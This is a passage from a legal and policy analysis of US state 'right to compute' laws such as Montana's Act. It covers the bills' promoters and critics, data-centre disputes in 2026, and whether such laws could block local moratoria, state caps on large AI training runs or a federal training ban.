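Ammon called CACR 6 a "conversation starter" and told Pluribus News that he drafted it largely because of President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The idea came from Steve Cobb, a former New Hampshire resident who had launched a right-to-compute website and worked for a Dubai-based AI start-up. Cobb was particularly concerned about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful models had the governor not vetoed it. Neither the ALEC model nor HB 1124 mentions training, but some of the people who started the movement had rules on large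 training runs in mind.

### Ohio, South Carolina and the rest

Ohio's HB 392 follows Montana's law more closely than ALEC's model bill. It would limit new rules for some computing systems and require a risk management policy wherever AI controls critical infrastructure, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. It had received four committee hearings by early 2026. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* reports that nearly all the speakers supported it, and that opponents talked about data centres' water use, not about the right itself. In March the bill was still in a House committee. If it does not pass before Ohio's two-year legislative term ends in December 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

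The South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 4657* (2025) also keeps the infrastructure duty, requiring risk management policies. It would set out when government may restrict private computing, and its first "whereas" clause matches ALEC's. Three representatives filed it in December 2025. The bill's status page, the South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 4657* (2025), shows it in the House labour and commerce committee in March 2026, with no action after the January referral. The bill belonged to the 2025–2026 session and would have to be filed again in 2027.

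Reports of bills in two other states are harder to confirm. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* lists a right-to-compute bill in Virginia, and Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* lists one in South Dakota. Neither article gives a bill number, and Barkley and Chinault's list includes neither state. Gizmodo may have meant South Carolina. A Virginia law would matter more than most, because northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the world.

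A Senate committee introduced Idaho's SB 1067 in February 2025. According to Lee and Castro, the bill would have stopped the state, cities and counties from passing or applying any law that disrupts how people develop, train or use AI. It is the only one of these bills known to name training. It also classed AI as a "general-purpose technology" that should not face special regulation, and described computation as a form of expression that free-speech law protects. Montana's Act makes every restriction on computing pass a hard test, whereas Idaho's bill would have ruled out special rules for AI. It would clearly have blocked a ban on large training runs, but probably not a noise limit that applied to every building in town. The bill went to another committee three days after its introduction and got no further.

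Montana's law therefore appears to be the only one in force as of late November 2026. The state's legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, so it can first amend the law in a regular session in January 2027.

### Who promotes the bills

The publicly known promoters are free-market think tanks. Montana's bill came from the Frontier Institute, and Zolnikov, its sponsor, serves on the institute's board, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. The Buckeye Institute testified for Ohio's bill, the Palmetto Promise Institute backed South Carolina's, and the Mackinac Center wants one for Michigan. The Abundance Institute has worked in several states. Chinault testified in New Hampshire, and Barkley argued for the Ohio bill in the *Columbus Dispatch*. The State Policy Network, which links such groups, published their joint article on its site. Adam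 Thierer of the R Street Institute, also a free-market group, praised the Montana bill on social media as soon as Zolnikov introduced it.

Critics suspect technology companies are behind the campaign. Leslie Zellers is a lawyer at the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state laws that take powers away from cities. She told Route Fifty that big technology companies and "corporate special interests" appear to have used their influence to move these bills. She did not cite a payment or a lobbying record. Gizmodo notes that the bills appeared as companies were spending billions on data centres, and that Meta advertised such projects in the capitals of Iowa, California, Utah and Florida. Neither article lists a right-to-compute bill in any of those four states.

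None of these accounts documents industry money, though it could well be involved, since companies that build data centres would benefit and think tanks seldom name all their donors. The closest thing to a documented interest is Zolnikov's seat on the board of the institute that produced his bill.

### The case for the bills

Thierer told Pluribus News that a right to compute "essentially reverses the burden of proof", so that innovators are "innocent until proven guilty". ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter from ALEC's lobbying affiliate, adds that such a right would keep government focused on threats it has evidence for. It also argues that lawmakers should punish illegal conduct rather than restrict the tool.

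A compute threshold, by contrast, regulates the tool before anyone has done harm with it. Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that needs special approval because its home server is too powerful. They cite SB 1047 as a step in that direction, though they concede that its thresholds were meant only for the largest developers.

The family has little to fear from the thresholds now under discussion. A server with eight of the AI chips described in the first section would take about 400 years to perform 10^26 operations, and about 40 years to reach the Sanders–Casar bill's lower threshold of 10^25. But Barkley and Chinault mainly worry about precedent, since a state that may license computing above one threshold can later choose a lower one. This argument is stronger than it may look, because fixed thresholds go out of date. A lasting training ban would need an agency that can lower the threshold,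 and its supporters would need to explain where the reductions would stop.

Several promoters also say the laws protect small companies. Ammon said he did not want "three giant companies controlling the whole space", and Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute warned that rules on developers could stifle start-ups and open-source models. The argument has some force against laws like Colorado's AI Act, which Barkley and Chinault say covers small businesses. It is much weaker against a training ban, because a limit at 10^26 operations would restrict a handful of very large companies, and they would be the ones to benefit if a court struck it down.

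ALEC Action points to the volume of legislation, citing more than 2,000 AI bills across the 50 states and over 100 new laws in 2025. The count covers AI and related technologies, so it does not show how many of those laws restricted computing. Promoters also expect right-to-compute laws to attract investment. Chinault told New Hampshire legislators that HB 1124 would send "a clear signal to entrepreneurs, researchers, and employers". That may be so, but Barkley and Chinault's article gives no figures from Montana, where a right-to-compute law has been in force since April 2025.

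### The case against them

The Local Solutions Support Center counted 12 bills in nine states that would limit local power over AI. According to Route Fifty, only five of those are right-to-compute bills: two in New Hampshire and one each in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. The rest include bills in Georgia and Florida on AI from foreign countries, and bills in Illinois and New Hampshire that would forbid local governments to regulate AI. The New Hampshire bill to forbid local regulation has already failed.

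Zellers also objects to the principle. She argues that no right is absolute and that her right to compute "ends when there are legitimate government reasons for regulating access to AI". She compares AI rules to bans on indoor smoking. Promoters would agree that no right is absolute, but they disagree with her about how strong the government's reason must be. Zellers would accept a legitimate reason, while these laws require a compelling one.

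Her examples are protecting minors and keeping older people from falling for scams. She could have chosen stronger ones, because the ALEC model and HB 1124 both list harm to minors from deepfakes and conduct that defrauds the public as compelling interests. In its reply to critics, ALEC Action argues that the New Hampshire bill would "explicitly permit" efforts to fight fraud and deepfakes and to deal with nuisances from data centres, so the right is not a loophole for bad actors.

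"Permit" is too strong because the list establishes only that the government's purpose is good enough, and a particular rule must still pass the rest of the test. For instance, a state that required every AI developer to watermark synthetic video could cite the deepfake example, but a developer could answer that prosecuting people who knowingly spread harmful fakes would serve the same purpose with less interference.

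The critics' case is more persuasive for harms that are not on the list. Water use and rising electricity bills come up most in the debate over data centres, and neither fits easily under "common law nuisances". A county could still argue that they are compelling, but its position would be weaker than it is now.

Supporters of these bills do not all want the same safeguards. Barkley and Chinault recommend that such laws keep targeted protections for critical infrastructure, such as a human override. ALEC's model bill has no such protections, and neither does HB 1124, which they praise in the same article.

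Eric Gastfriend, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, told Pluribus News that the idea of right-to-compute laws was "deeply out of touch" because polls repeatedly show support for rules on AI. He did not name the polls. Better polling data has become available in the nearly two years since.

### The politics after November 2026

Restrictions on data centres won almost everywhere in the local votes of 3 November 2026. The one clear exception was a town in North Dakota, although a few results were still pending. An NBC exit poll found that 76% of voters opposed new data centres in their own communities and 56% considered data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice of candidate for Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*.

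Those voters were judging a building near their homes. People often oppose a local project of a kind they accept elsewhere, and someone who objects to the noise of cooling fans may have no view on training runs. The poll is therefore poor evidence of support for a training ban, but it is good evidence about right-to-compute bills, because they would make it harder for these communities to impose the restrictions they just voted for. In a state with such a law, a landowner or developer could immediately challenge the new restriction in court.

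Some Republicans are hostile to data centres too. Texas legislators began filing bills for 2027 on 9 November, and at least five of the bills would end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. The National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption* reports that 23 of the 31 current or newly elected senators backed one of them by the end of the day. The exemption was expected to cost $14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget cycle, and the state now expects it to cost $3.3 billion in 2028–29. Texas has also paused grid connections and environmental permits for data centres until an audit finishes in December. Another bill would require a state permit to build a computing site of 75 megawatts or more. A 20-megawatt site would not need the permit, though it could perform 10^26 operations in about four months.

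The US House voted 417 to 3 in September for a bill that would push state regulators to consider making the largest data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

Democratic gains make right-to-compute bills harder to pass in some states. Republicans sponsored the bills in Montana, New Hampshire, Ohio and South Carolina. Texas, which has no such law, will have a Democratic governor who wants to halt new projects. But Democrats have also supported the bills, joining unanimous votes in Montana's Senate and in the New Hampshire House committee. Those votes came before the ballot measures, when most legislators had probably heard little from constituents about data centres.

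The Mackinac Center argues that states can deal with zoning and resource use separately from the right to compute. That is true only if the bill separates them. The Montana and ALEC definitions cover infrastructure as well as chips and code. A sponsor in 2027 could exclude the siting, power and water use of data centres from the definition. Such a bill would avoid most of the opposition that has arisen since 2025 and would protect training runs just as strongly.

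## How the strict test would apply to a state or local limit on training

No court had ruled on the Montana Act by late November 2026, but the first known lawsuit under it had begun early that month. CubCloud AI, a Missoula company with 18 employees, sued the city over a zoning change that makes it very hard to open a data centre there. The dispute is not about AI training, but a judge who decides it may have to settle how far the Act reaches and how much proof a government must provide. A challenge to a training limit would raise the same issues.

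### How Montana governments have dealt with the Act

Missoula's old zoning code counted a building as a data centre only if computing equipment filled at least half the floor. In October, the city council replaced that rule with one based on the building's purpose (Kidston, *With eyes on Legislature, city adopts new data center definition*). City attorney Ryan Sudbury said a traditional data centre would now be barred because it processes data for outside customers. An office may still have its own server room. The code allows standalone data centres in one type of industrial zone, but the city has not assigned that zone to any land, according to KPAX's *City of Missoula looking to amend zoning code*.

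CubCloud runs an 850-square-foot data centre in an industrial area near the airport and wants to add a separate building for more machines. It argues that the ordinance violates the Act and that the new building would cause no noise, smell or other nuisance. Its lawyers, from the free-market Goldwater Institute in Arizona, hope to set a precedent for other states, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026).

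CubCloud's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, agrees that much larger data centres should be strictly regulated. He compared his firm to a local grocery and the big operators to Walmart in MTPR's *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (2026). The Act makes no such distinction, so if CubCloud wins, the big operators will cite the ruling too. Kendall Cotton, head of the Frontier Institute, the think tank behind the Act, said that it covers computing "on a small scale or a big scale", according to KPAX's *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*.

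The city replies that the Act does not let data-centre companies "locate wherever they please". That is a reasonable reading of a law about using computers, but the ordinance has a weakness because it depends partly on whose data the machines process, which has nothing to do with their noise or water use. The city's better defence may be that CubCloud sued too early, since the company complies with the code today and the reports of the suit mention no permit that the city has refused. Only the state Supreme Court can settle the question for all of Montana, because a ruling from Judge Shane Vannatta's trial court would not bind judges elsewhere in the state.

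Counties have already changed their plans because of the Act. Missoula County's lawyers advised that it "likely makes an outright local ban untenable" (Kidston, *Missoula County accepts report in pursuit of data center regulations*). County staff think they can still regulate noise, backup power, water use and location. In Yellowstone County, where the company Quantica is building a data centre on 5,000 acres, the commission's chair, Mark Morse, said, "We don't know what we have the power to do" (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). The commissioners have since drafted a letter asking legislators to clarify the Act and preserve local zoning. Morse accepts that any change would come too late to affect Quantica (KTVQ, *Yellowstone County commissioners make move to gain more control over data centers*).

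News coverage of these disputes mentions no opinion on the Act from the state's attorney general, Austin Knudsen. He entered a data-centre case in November, but only to defend a filing deadline that had kept a local initiative off the ballot in Butte-Silver Bow County, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Montana Attorney General will intervene in data center ballot case* (2026). A similar initiative in Yellowstone County also missed the deadline. According to Drew's *Montana counties take different approaches to data center regulation*, county lawyers there doubted it was legal anyway, because the Montana Supreme Court had recently ruled against a citizens' initiative on wind farms in *Treasure County v. Edlund*. So ordinary election and zoning law has stopped more local limits in Montana than the Act has.

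### What courts have done with similar rights

Since no judge has applied the Act, the best guide to its force is how state courts have treated other rights in state constitutions.

| Case | Right claimed | Law challenged | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. State* (Montana, 1996) | To pursue employment | A rule barring state property appraisers from private appraisal work | Strict scrutiny | The state lost |
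| *Montana Cannabis Industry Association v. State* (Montana, 2012) | To pursue employment and health, and to privacy | A 2011 law that restricted the sale of medical marijuana | Rational basis | The court threw out an order blocking parts of the law |
| *Held v. State* (Montana, 2024) | To a clean and healthful environment | A ban on considering greenhouse gases in state environmental reviews | Strict scrutiny | The state lost, 6 to 1 |
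| *State v. Shanklin* (Missouri, 2017) | To farm, under a 2014 amendment | The criminal ban on growing marijuana | None, because the right did not cover the crop | The conviction stood |
| *State v. Merritt* (Missouri, 2015) | To bear arms | A ban on gun possession by felons | Strict scrutiny | The ban survived |
| *State v. Draughter* (Louisiana, 2013) | To bear arms, under a 2012 amendment that requires strict scrutiny | A similar ban, applied to a man still under state supervision | Strict scrutiny | The ban survived |

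*Wadsworth* is the most useful of these for a computing company. Montana's constitution does not mention a right to a job, but the court found one within the right to pursue "life's basic necessities". It then required the state to show a compelling interest and to use the least burdensome means of serving it. The state could not justify its rule against moonlighting by appraisers, even though preventing conflicts of interest is a sensible aim. A company would argue that Montana's judges can likewise find a right to compute in the constitution, particularly since the legislature has said it is there.

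The cannabis decision makes that much harder. The court held that the right to pursue employment is not a right to pursue any particular business, and that the state may regulate a business to protect public health. It also noted that marijuana remained illegal under federal law. When the case returned in 2016, the court upheld most of the statute but struck down its ban on paying suppliers as irrational. Training a frontier model looks much more like a particular business than like work in general, so the court would probably review a training limit under the lenient test unless the Act, or a new amendment, required a stricter one.

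Mark Shanklin hoped that Missouri's right-to-farm amendment would cancel his marijuana conviction, but the state's Supreme Court decided that voters had not meant to repeal the drug laws. In the gun cases, the courts did apply strict scrutiny, and the governments still won. Merritt, a felon, committed his offence before Missouri's 2014 amendment required strict scrutiny for gun laws, but the court used that test anyway because it already considered the right to bear arms fundamental. In *State v. Clay* (2016), it applied the amended text to another felon and reached the same result.

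A training limit would probably be harder to defend under strict scrutiny than the gun bans in these rulings. Those bans were familiar and the defendants were convicted felons, while a training limit would be new and would restrict companies that had broken no law.

Statutes that impose the strict test are a closer match for the Act. The best known is the federal Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which bars the federal government from substantially burdening religious practice unless it uses the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court assumed that the government had a compelling interest in making employers' health plans cover contraception, but ruled against it because it had already arranged another way to provide the coverage to employees of religious non-profits. A training limit could fail in the same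 way. A judge might readily accept that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, then ask why inspections or safety tests would not be enough.

### Example: a county moratorium on data centres

Missoula County's commissioners approved a one-year moratorium on new and expanded data centres on 9 July 2026. It covers the county outside the city of Missoula, so CubCloud's suit does not challenge it. Krambu, an Idaho company, prompted the moratorium by proposing to turn part of an old mill at Bonner into an AI data centre of up to 29 megawatts. With the chips described in the first section, a 29-megawatt site could perform 10^26 operations in about 80 days.

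To sue, a plaintiff would need a site and a project that the moratorium has stopped. Krambu would struggle to qualify because the mill's owner withdrew his support for its application after hearing from the public. Suppose another company owns an industrial plot in the county and has an application ready.

The company would ask a state district court to declare that the moratorium conflicts with the Act and to bar the county from enforcing it. It would probably also argue that there was no emergency, because Montana counties can adopt this kind of interim zoning only to deal with one. The zoning can last one year and be extended once for another year. A data-centre owner in Minnesota has made a related argument, that the city of Eagan had no authority to impose its moratorium, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

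The county would argue that a building site is not a computer, but that argument is weak under the Act's broad definitions. The county would also argue that the company must first prove that the temporary pause on building infringes its property or speech rights. If the judge agreed, the company would probably lose, because courts rarely find that such a pause violates either.

If the judge applies the Act, the county must justify the moratorium, which is the main practical difference the Act makes. Tennessee has no such law, so lawyers for ExoticRidge, a company fighting a ban in Hawkins County, have to argue that the ban has "no rational connection" to public health and safety, according to the Beacon Center of Tennessee's *ExoticRidge v. Hawkins County*.

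Missoula County's best evidence is local experience. The Flathead Beacon's *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) reports that a cryptocurrency mine at the same mill caused noise and energy problems between 2017 and 2020. Noise also fits the Act's nuisance example most easily. The county's planning director, Karen Hughes, put more weight on energy and water. She said that backup generation for a 37-megawatt data centre would match the needs of every household in Missoula. Those harms are serious, but the county would still have to persuade the judge that they are compelling.

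County staff finished a study of these effects in October, three months after the vote. Interim zoning law allows the county to act before studying the effects, but requires it to start the study within 30 days of acting. The Act requires restrictions to be "demonstrably necessary", and the company would argue that the commissioners had not shown that the restriction was necessary when they voted.

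The county's weakest point is tailoring. The moratorium covers data centres of every size, although the county's own study sorts them into three types from large to small. The county also had other tools, since its 2021 rules already confined data centres to industrial zones, required a special exemption next to homes and made operators bring new renewable power onto the grid. The county could reply that it wrote those rules for much smaller facilities and needs a pause to update them. A judge might well accept that for one year. A second year would be harder to defend, particularly since staff recommended it partly because they expected the legislature to change the law.

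Montana's injunction statute has followed the federal test since 2023. To stop enforcement during the lawsuit, the company would have to show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm no later remedy could repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. Lost profits usually do not count as irreparable harm, but the Act provides no damages, so the company could argue that it would never be compensated for the delay.

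A court can move quickly. In a case that rested on different claims, a federal judge let a homeless shelter in Kalispell operate again 52 days after the city revoked its permit in September 2024, according to *Flathead Warming Center*, by the Institute for Justice, which represents the shelter. Speed matters because a full trial and appeal could easily outlast a one-year moratorium. The judge might then dismiss the case because there was nothing left to decide, so the ruling on the injunction might be the only one the company gets.

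### Example: a state cap at 10^26 operations

Suppose the Montana legislature, in its 2027 session, bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations within the state. Quantica plans to have 7,000 megawatts of generating capacity at its site near Broadview, according to KTVQ's *Yellowstone County asks judge to weigh in on legality of data-center initiative*. If all that power went to chips like those in the first section, they would reach the cap in about eight hours.

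A developer with a definite plan for a training run above the cap could sue, and so could a data-centre owner with a customer planning one. The attorney general would normally defend the statute, but he might refuse. In November Knudsen told a federal court that he would not defend a voter-approved ban on corporate political spending because he believes it violates the First Amendment. He could take the same view of a cap on training. The governor's lawyers or a group that supports the cap would then have to try to defend it.

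The developer's claim under the Act would almost certainly fail because a legislature can change or repeal any ordinary statute passed by an earlier one. Chief Justice John Marshall stated this rule in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). The main exception, which decided that case, protects contracts and property already acquired under the earlier law. A company with a signed agreement from the state might have a separate claim that does not depend on the Act.

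The result would be clearest if legislators wrote into the cap that it applies despite the Act. If they did not, the developer could argue that courts are reluctant to find that one statute has implicitly repealed part of another, so both laws stand and the cap must pass the strict test. But a judge would probably still give the cap priority because it is the later and more specific law.

Congress tried to prevent this kind of silent exception in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which applies to later federal laws unless they exclude it by name. But Justice Antonin Scalia argued in *Lockhart v. United States* (2005) that such clauses cannot bind a later Congress that makes its intention clear. Montana's law has no such clause, so the developer has less statutory support than a religious plaintiff has.

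The Act would matter more if the legislature let an agency update the threshold. Suppose the statute set the limit at 10^26 and let an agency adjust it "as necessary", and the agency lowered it to 10^25. The new limit would be a regulation, which the Act covers, so the developer could demand that the agency prove it was necessary. To make a cap last, legislators would need to exempt the agency's decisions as well as their own.

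The developer's other state claim would rest on the constitution, citing the legislature's finding that it includes a right to compute. The cannabis decision suggests that the Montana Supreme Court would not accept that finding. The court would then apply the lenient test, and the developer would have to show that no reasonable legislator could connect very large training runs with danger. That would be very hard to show when the heads of leading AI companies have themselves asked for the power to halt dangerous models.

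If the court applied strict scrutiny, the burden of proof would shift to the state. It would need expert witnesses, results from tests of dangerous capabilities, and an explanation of why the threshold belongs at 10^26 operations. The developer would reply that the threshold covers harmless models and misses dangerous ones that need less compute. It would propose less restrictive rules, such as requiring secure facilities and an inspection before release. Its strongest argument would be that a developer barred from training in Montana could use a data centre in Wyoming, so the cap would do little to prevent the harm.

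The state could answer that last point with *Held*, where its own lawyers argued that Montana's emissions were too small to affect the global climate and the court did not accept that as a reason to do nothing. But the plaintiffs in *Held* were enforcing a constitutional right, whereas here the state would be restricting one and would have to show that the restriction works. On present evidence, a flat cap in one state would probably fail strict scrutiny, while a rule requiring testing and security for the same training runs would have a much better chance.

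A court would be unlikely to suspend the cap during the lawsuit. The developer could rarely show that it was likely to win, and if it could rent machines in another state, the main harm to it would be the extra cost.

### Why a constitutional amendment would be different

If Montana's constitution contained the same words as the Act, the developer would not have to convince a court that the right exists. The cap would have to pass strict scrutiny however clearly legislators had written it, and a law exempting it from the right would be unconstitutional. Voters in Missouri and Louisiana wrote strict scrutiny of gun restrictions into their constitutions, and New Hampshire's failed amendment would have given computing similar protection in broader terms than Montana's Act.

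Two-thirds of Montana's 150 legislators can propose a constitutional amendment, which a majority of voters must then approve. The Act received 111 votes, 11 more than an amendment would have needed. Some of those legislators might have opposed a constitutional version, and voters who have watched the fight over data centres might reject one. But if it passed, a later legislature that wanted to cap training would have to win in court or ask voters to change the constitution again, which could take longer than a dangerous training run.

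The wording of an amendment would still matter. Missouri's amendment guarantees farming "forever" but did not protect Shanklin. An amendment that protected computing only "for lawful purposes" would reopen the argument over what "lawful" means, with much more at stake.

### The right to a healthful environment

Montana's constitution contains a right that could support limits on data centres. Article II, section 3 lists the right to a clean and healthful environment beside the right to acquire property, and the state courts treat the environmental right as fundamental. In *Held*, the court struck down a statute that stopped agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews.

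A county defending a limit on data centres could therefore argue that protecting the local aquifer is a constitutional duty as well as a compelling interest. The constitution takes precedence over the Act, and a judge would try to interpret the two consistently. The easiest way to do that is to treat serious environmental harm as a compelling interest under the Act, since legislators said their four examples of such interests were not a complete list.

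Residents might also challenge the Act itself if it prevented a county from protecting their water. That case would be harder than *Held* because the law in *Held* forbade agencies to consider a whole category of harm, whereas the Act lets a government restrict computing when it can prove that the restriction is necessary. A judge would probably want to see a county try to protect the water and fail before deciding that the Act had violated anyone's rights. The reach of the environmental right is also still in dispute. A second *Held* case was pending in a state court in 2026, and the sponsor of a 2025 law had joined it, according to the caption of the ACLU's *Motion for Leave of the American Civil Liberties Union of Montana* (2026).

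The environmental right would give much less support to a training cap. Two training runs of 10^26 operations could have very different effects on Montana's air if one used power from a new wind farm and the other used diesel generators. If the state relied on this right, it would be pushed towards limits on power and water use, which would slow training in Montana without addressing what the models can do.

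### The cost of being sued

A lawsuit can lead a county to drop a limit on data centres even if no court rules against the county. Hill County in Texas adopted a moratorium, and a developer sued in federal court on 27 May 2026. The developer sought $100 million, mainly arguing that the county had taken the developer's property without payment, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). By early June the county had replaced the moratorium with an approval process, according to the same firm's *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026).

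Texas has no right-to-compute law, and the firm thought the retreat reflected Texas counties' limited power to halt projects. So the case is better evidence about the effect of a very large damages claim than about the strict test. But a company suing under the Act could add a federal property claim to the same lawsuit, and a county commissioner would then consider the total amount at stake in both claims.

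The Act also makes regulating more expensive, because a county that must pass the strict test needs studies, experts and proof that it considered less restrictive rules. Missoula County had staff who could assess 13 kinds of impact in a few months, but many rural counties have no such staff. Cotton's group and the Goldwater Institute have set up a joint project to bring lawsuits against such rules, so a small company need not pay for one itself.

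Not every government has been deterred. Missoula County passed its moratorium 15 months after the Act took effect, and commissioners in Butte-Silver Bow voted in September to pursue one too, according to Thompson's *Butte-Silver Bow County commission votes to pursue temporary moratorium on data centers* (2026). The pressure can also lead to better rules. Residents near Missoula have drafted more than 70 pages of proposed zoning that regulates buildings and documented effects beyond the site, in the hope that this will count as narrow tailoring, according to KPAX's *Missoula community members craft proposed data center zoning regulations*.

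A county that wanted to limit training itself could not copy limits based on local effects such as noise, because the harm it feared would have no local effects to document before the training run. It would need experts on AI risk to make its case, and few counties would take that on. The legislature may also change the rules before any county has to. By November, legislators had already requested about 50 bill drafts on data centres for the 2027 session.

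## Whether a state law can stand against a federal training ban

Montana's Act binds only the state and its local governments, so Congress could ban large training runs without breaking it. A state might go further and declare that federal limits on AI do not apply inside its borders. Montana, Virginia and Missouri have each tried something similar with guns or health insurance, and all three lost in federal court. States do much better when they accept that a federal law is valid but refuse to help enforce it.

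### Why Congress can regulate training

Congress can legislate only on subjects the Constitution gives it. One of these is commerce "among the several States", which courts have read very broadly since the late 1930s. The leading modern case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), arose from a dispute over six marijuana plants.

Diane Monson grew marijuana as medicine at her home in California. State law allowed this, but federal law did not. In August 2002, county deputies and federal drug agents came to her house. The deputies concluded that she was obeying California law, but after a three-hour standoff, the federal agents destroyed her plants. Monson and another patient, Angel Raich, argued that Congress could not regulate marijuana that nobody sold and that never left the state.

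They lost 6 to 3. The majority relied on *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Federal rules allowed the farmer in that case 11.1 acres of wheat, but he sowed 23 and planned to use the excess on his own farm. His extra wheat alone made no difference to the national price, but extra wheat from thousands of such farmers would have. Congress can therefore regulate a class of economic activity that, taken together, substantially affects interstate commerce. Judges ask only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking so.

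A large training run meets this test more easily than the six plants did. A frontier developer usually buys its chips from outside the state and sells access to the finished model across the country. Even a company that trained a model only for its own use would affect the interstate market, as the farmer did, because it would otherwise have bought the service from someone else. Because a model is a file, Congress could also reasonably expect some models trained for use in one state to end up in others.

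The limits on Congress's commerce power don't help a developer much. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there is not an economic activity. In 2012, five justices concluded that the commerce power did not allow Congress to make people buy health insurance. A training ban would instead forbid something that companies already do for money. A student's private experiment might raise a harder question, but a training run of 10^26 operations would cost more than any student could pay.

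A developer could also ask the Supreme Court to narrow Congress's power over interstate commerce. In a *Raich* dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that "commerce" originally meant trade, as opposed to manufacturing and agriculture. On that view, Congress could regulate the sale of a model across state lines but perhaps not its training. No other justice joined that dissent, and adopting its view would put many federal drug, labour and environmental laws in doubt. A free-speech challenge to a training ban would be a separate and more serious argument.

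Monson and Raich also argued that obeying state law put them beyond the reach of Congress. The majority rejected this because the Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail whenever it conflicts with state law. By the same reasoning, a state law legalising large training runs would not protect anyone from a valid federal ban.

### Montana's home-made rifles

Montana's legislators tested that rule in 2009 with the Montana Firearms Freedom Act, which declared that federal law did not apply to guns made in Montana that stayed in the state. Makers had to stamp "Made in Montana" on a central metal part of each gun.

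Gary Marbut, the president of the Montana Shooting Sports Association, wanted to make a .22 calibre rifle called the Montana Buckaroo. Several hundred Montanans had offered to buy one if he made it without a federal licence. He asked the federal firearms bureau whether he could do so without fear of prosecution. An agent replied that making guns for sale without a licence was a federal crime, so Marbut sued.

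In *Montana Shooting Sports Ass'n v. Holder* (2013), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Montana and eight other western states, agreed that Marbut could sue because he had suppliers, designs and customers ready and the federal rules were costing him money. But it held that the state's exemption was "necessarily preempted and invalid", because Congress could rationally conclude that unlicensed rifles would leave Montana, since a buyer on the black market would not care about the stamp. The case ended when the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear Marbut's appeal in *Mont. Shooting Sports Ass'n v. Holder* (2014).

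The rifle case is the closest precedent on whether a state law could exempt Montana-trained models from a federal ban, and it binds federal trial judges in the state. Such a law would be even harder to defend than the rifle law because anyone can copy a model across a state line in minutes. The Goldwater Institute, whose lawyers now represent CubCloud against Missoula, also argued in the rifle case.

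### Virginia's law against the insurance mandate

In March 2010, Virginia's legislature responded to the Affordable Care Act, which required most people to buy health insurance or pay a penalty, by passing a bill that said no resident "shall be required" to have insurance. The state's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, sued on the day President Obama signed the federal law, a day before Virginia's governor signed the state bill. He said the conflict between the two laws injured Virginia.

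A trial judge agreed and ruled the mandate unconstitutional. In *Virginia ex rel. Cuccinelli v. Sebelius* (2011), the Fourth Circuit ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether the mandate was valid. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of its own, and the mandate required nothing of Virginia. The state's new law did not create an injury either, because it regulated nobody and set up no programme. The judges warned that a state could otherwise pass a law against Social Security taxes and then sue to abolish them.

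The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, objected to this reasoning in *Why the Fourth Circuit was wrong about Virginia's lawsuit*, arguing that states may define individual rights and go to court to defend them. That argument is reasonable when applied to a state's own officials, but it is much weaker against Congress, because a state cannot give its residents a right to ignore federal law. The Supreme Court declined Virginia's appeal on 29 June 2012, according to SCOTUSblog's *Virginia v. Sebelius* (2012). It had upheld the mandate as a tax in another case a day earlier.

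Montana's attorney general would face the same obstacle if he relied on the Right to Compute Act to challenge a federal training ban. Unlike Virginia's law, which regulated no one, the Act regulates the state's own agencies and counties. But a federal ban would not stop Montana from enforcing the Act against them, so the state would have no injury to sue over. Developers could sue for themselves and would have no trouble showing an injury.

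### Missouri's gun law

Missouri's legislators went further than Virginia's by making their protest enforceable. Their Second Amendment Preservation Act of 2021 listed types of federal gun rules, such as registration and tracking, and declared them "invalid to this state". It barred state and local officials from enforcing those rules and let private citizens sue police departments that did, with a penalty of $50,000 per violation. State officials withdrew people and resources from joint work with federal agents, and the federal government sued.

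Missouri replied that a state may refuse to help enforce federal law, whatever its reasons. In *United States v. State of Missouri* (2024), the Eighth Circuit agreed that Missouri could withhold its help, but said it could not do so by "purporting to invalidate federal law". Because every part of the Act depended on the claim that federal law was invalid, the court blocked all of it.

The distinction is open to criticism. If a state may recall its officers for any reason, it is odd that a declaration elsewhere in the statute could make the recall unlawful. Verdict's *Judge States as They Do, Not as They Say* (2024), a legal commentary, calls the reasoning inadequate but allows that the result may be right. Missouri asked the Supreme Court whether federal judges may second-guess a state's reasons for withholding help, but the Court declined the case on 6 October 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's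 *Missouri v. United States* (2025). The Hill's *Supreme Court turns away Missouri’s bid to revive gun law* reports that the Trump administration had opposed the appeal but wanted the order against Missouri narrowed. The ruling therefore still binds federal judges in seven midwestern and plains states, but not in Montana.

### What a state may withhold

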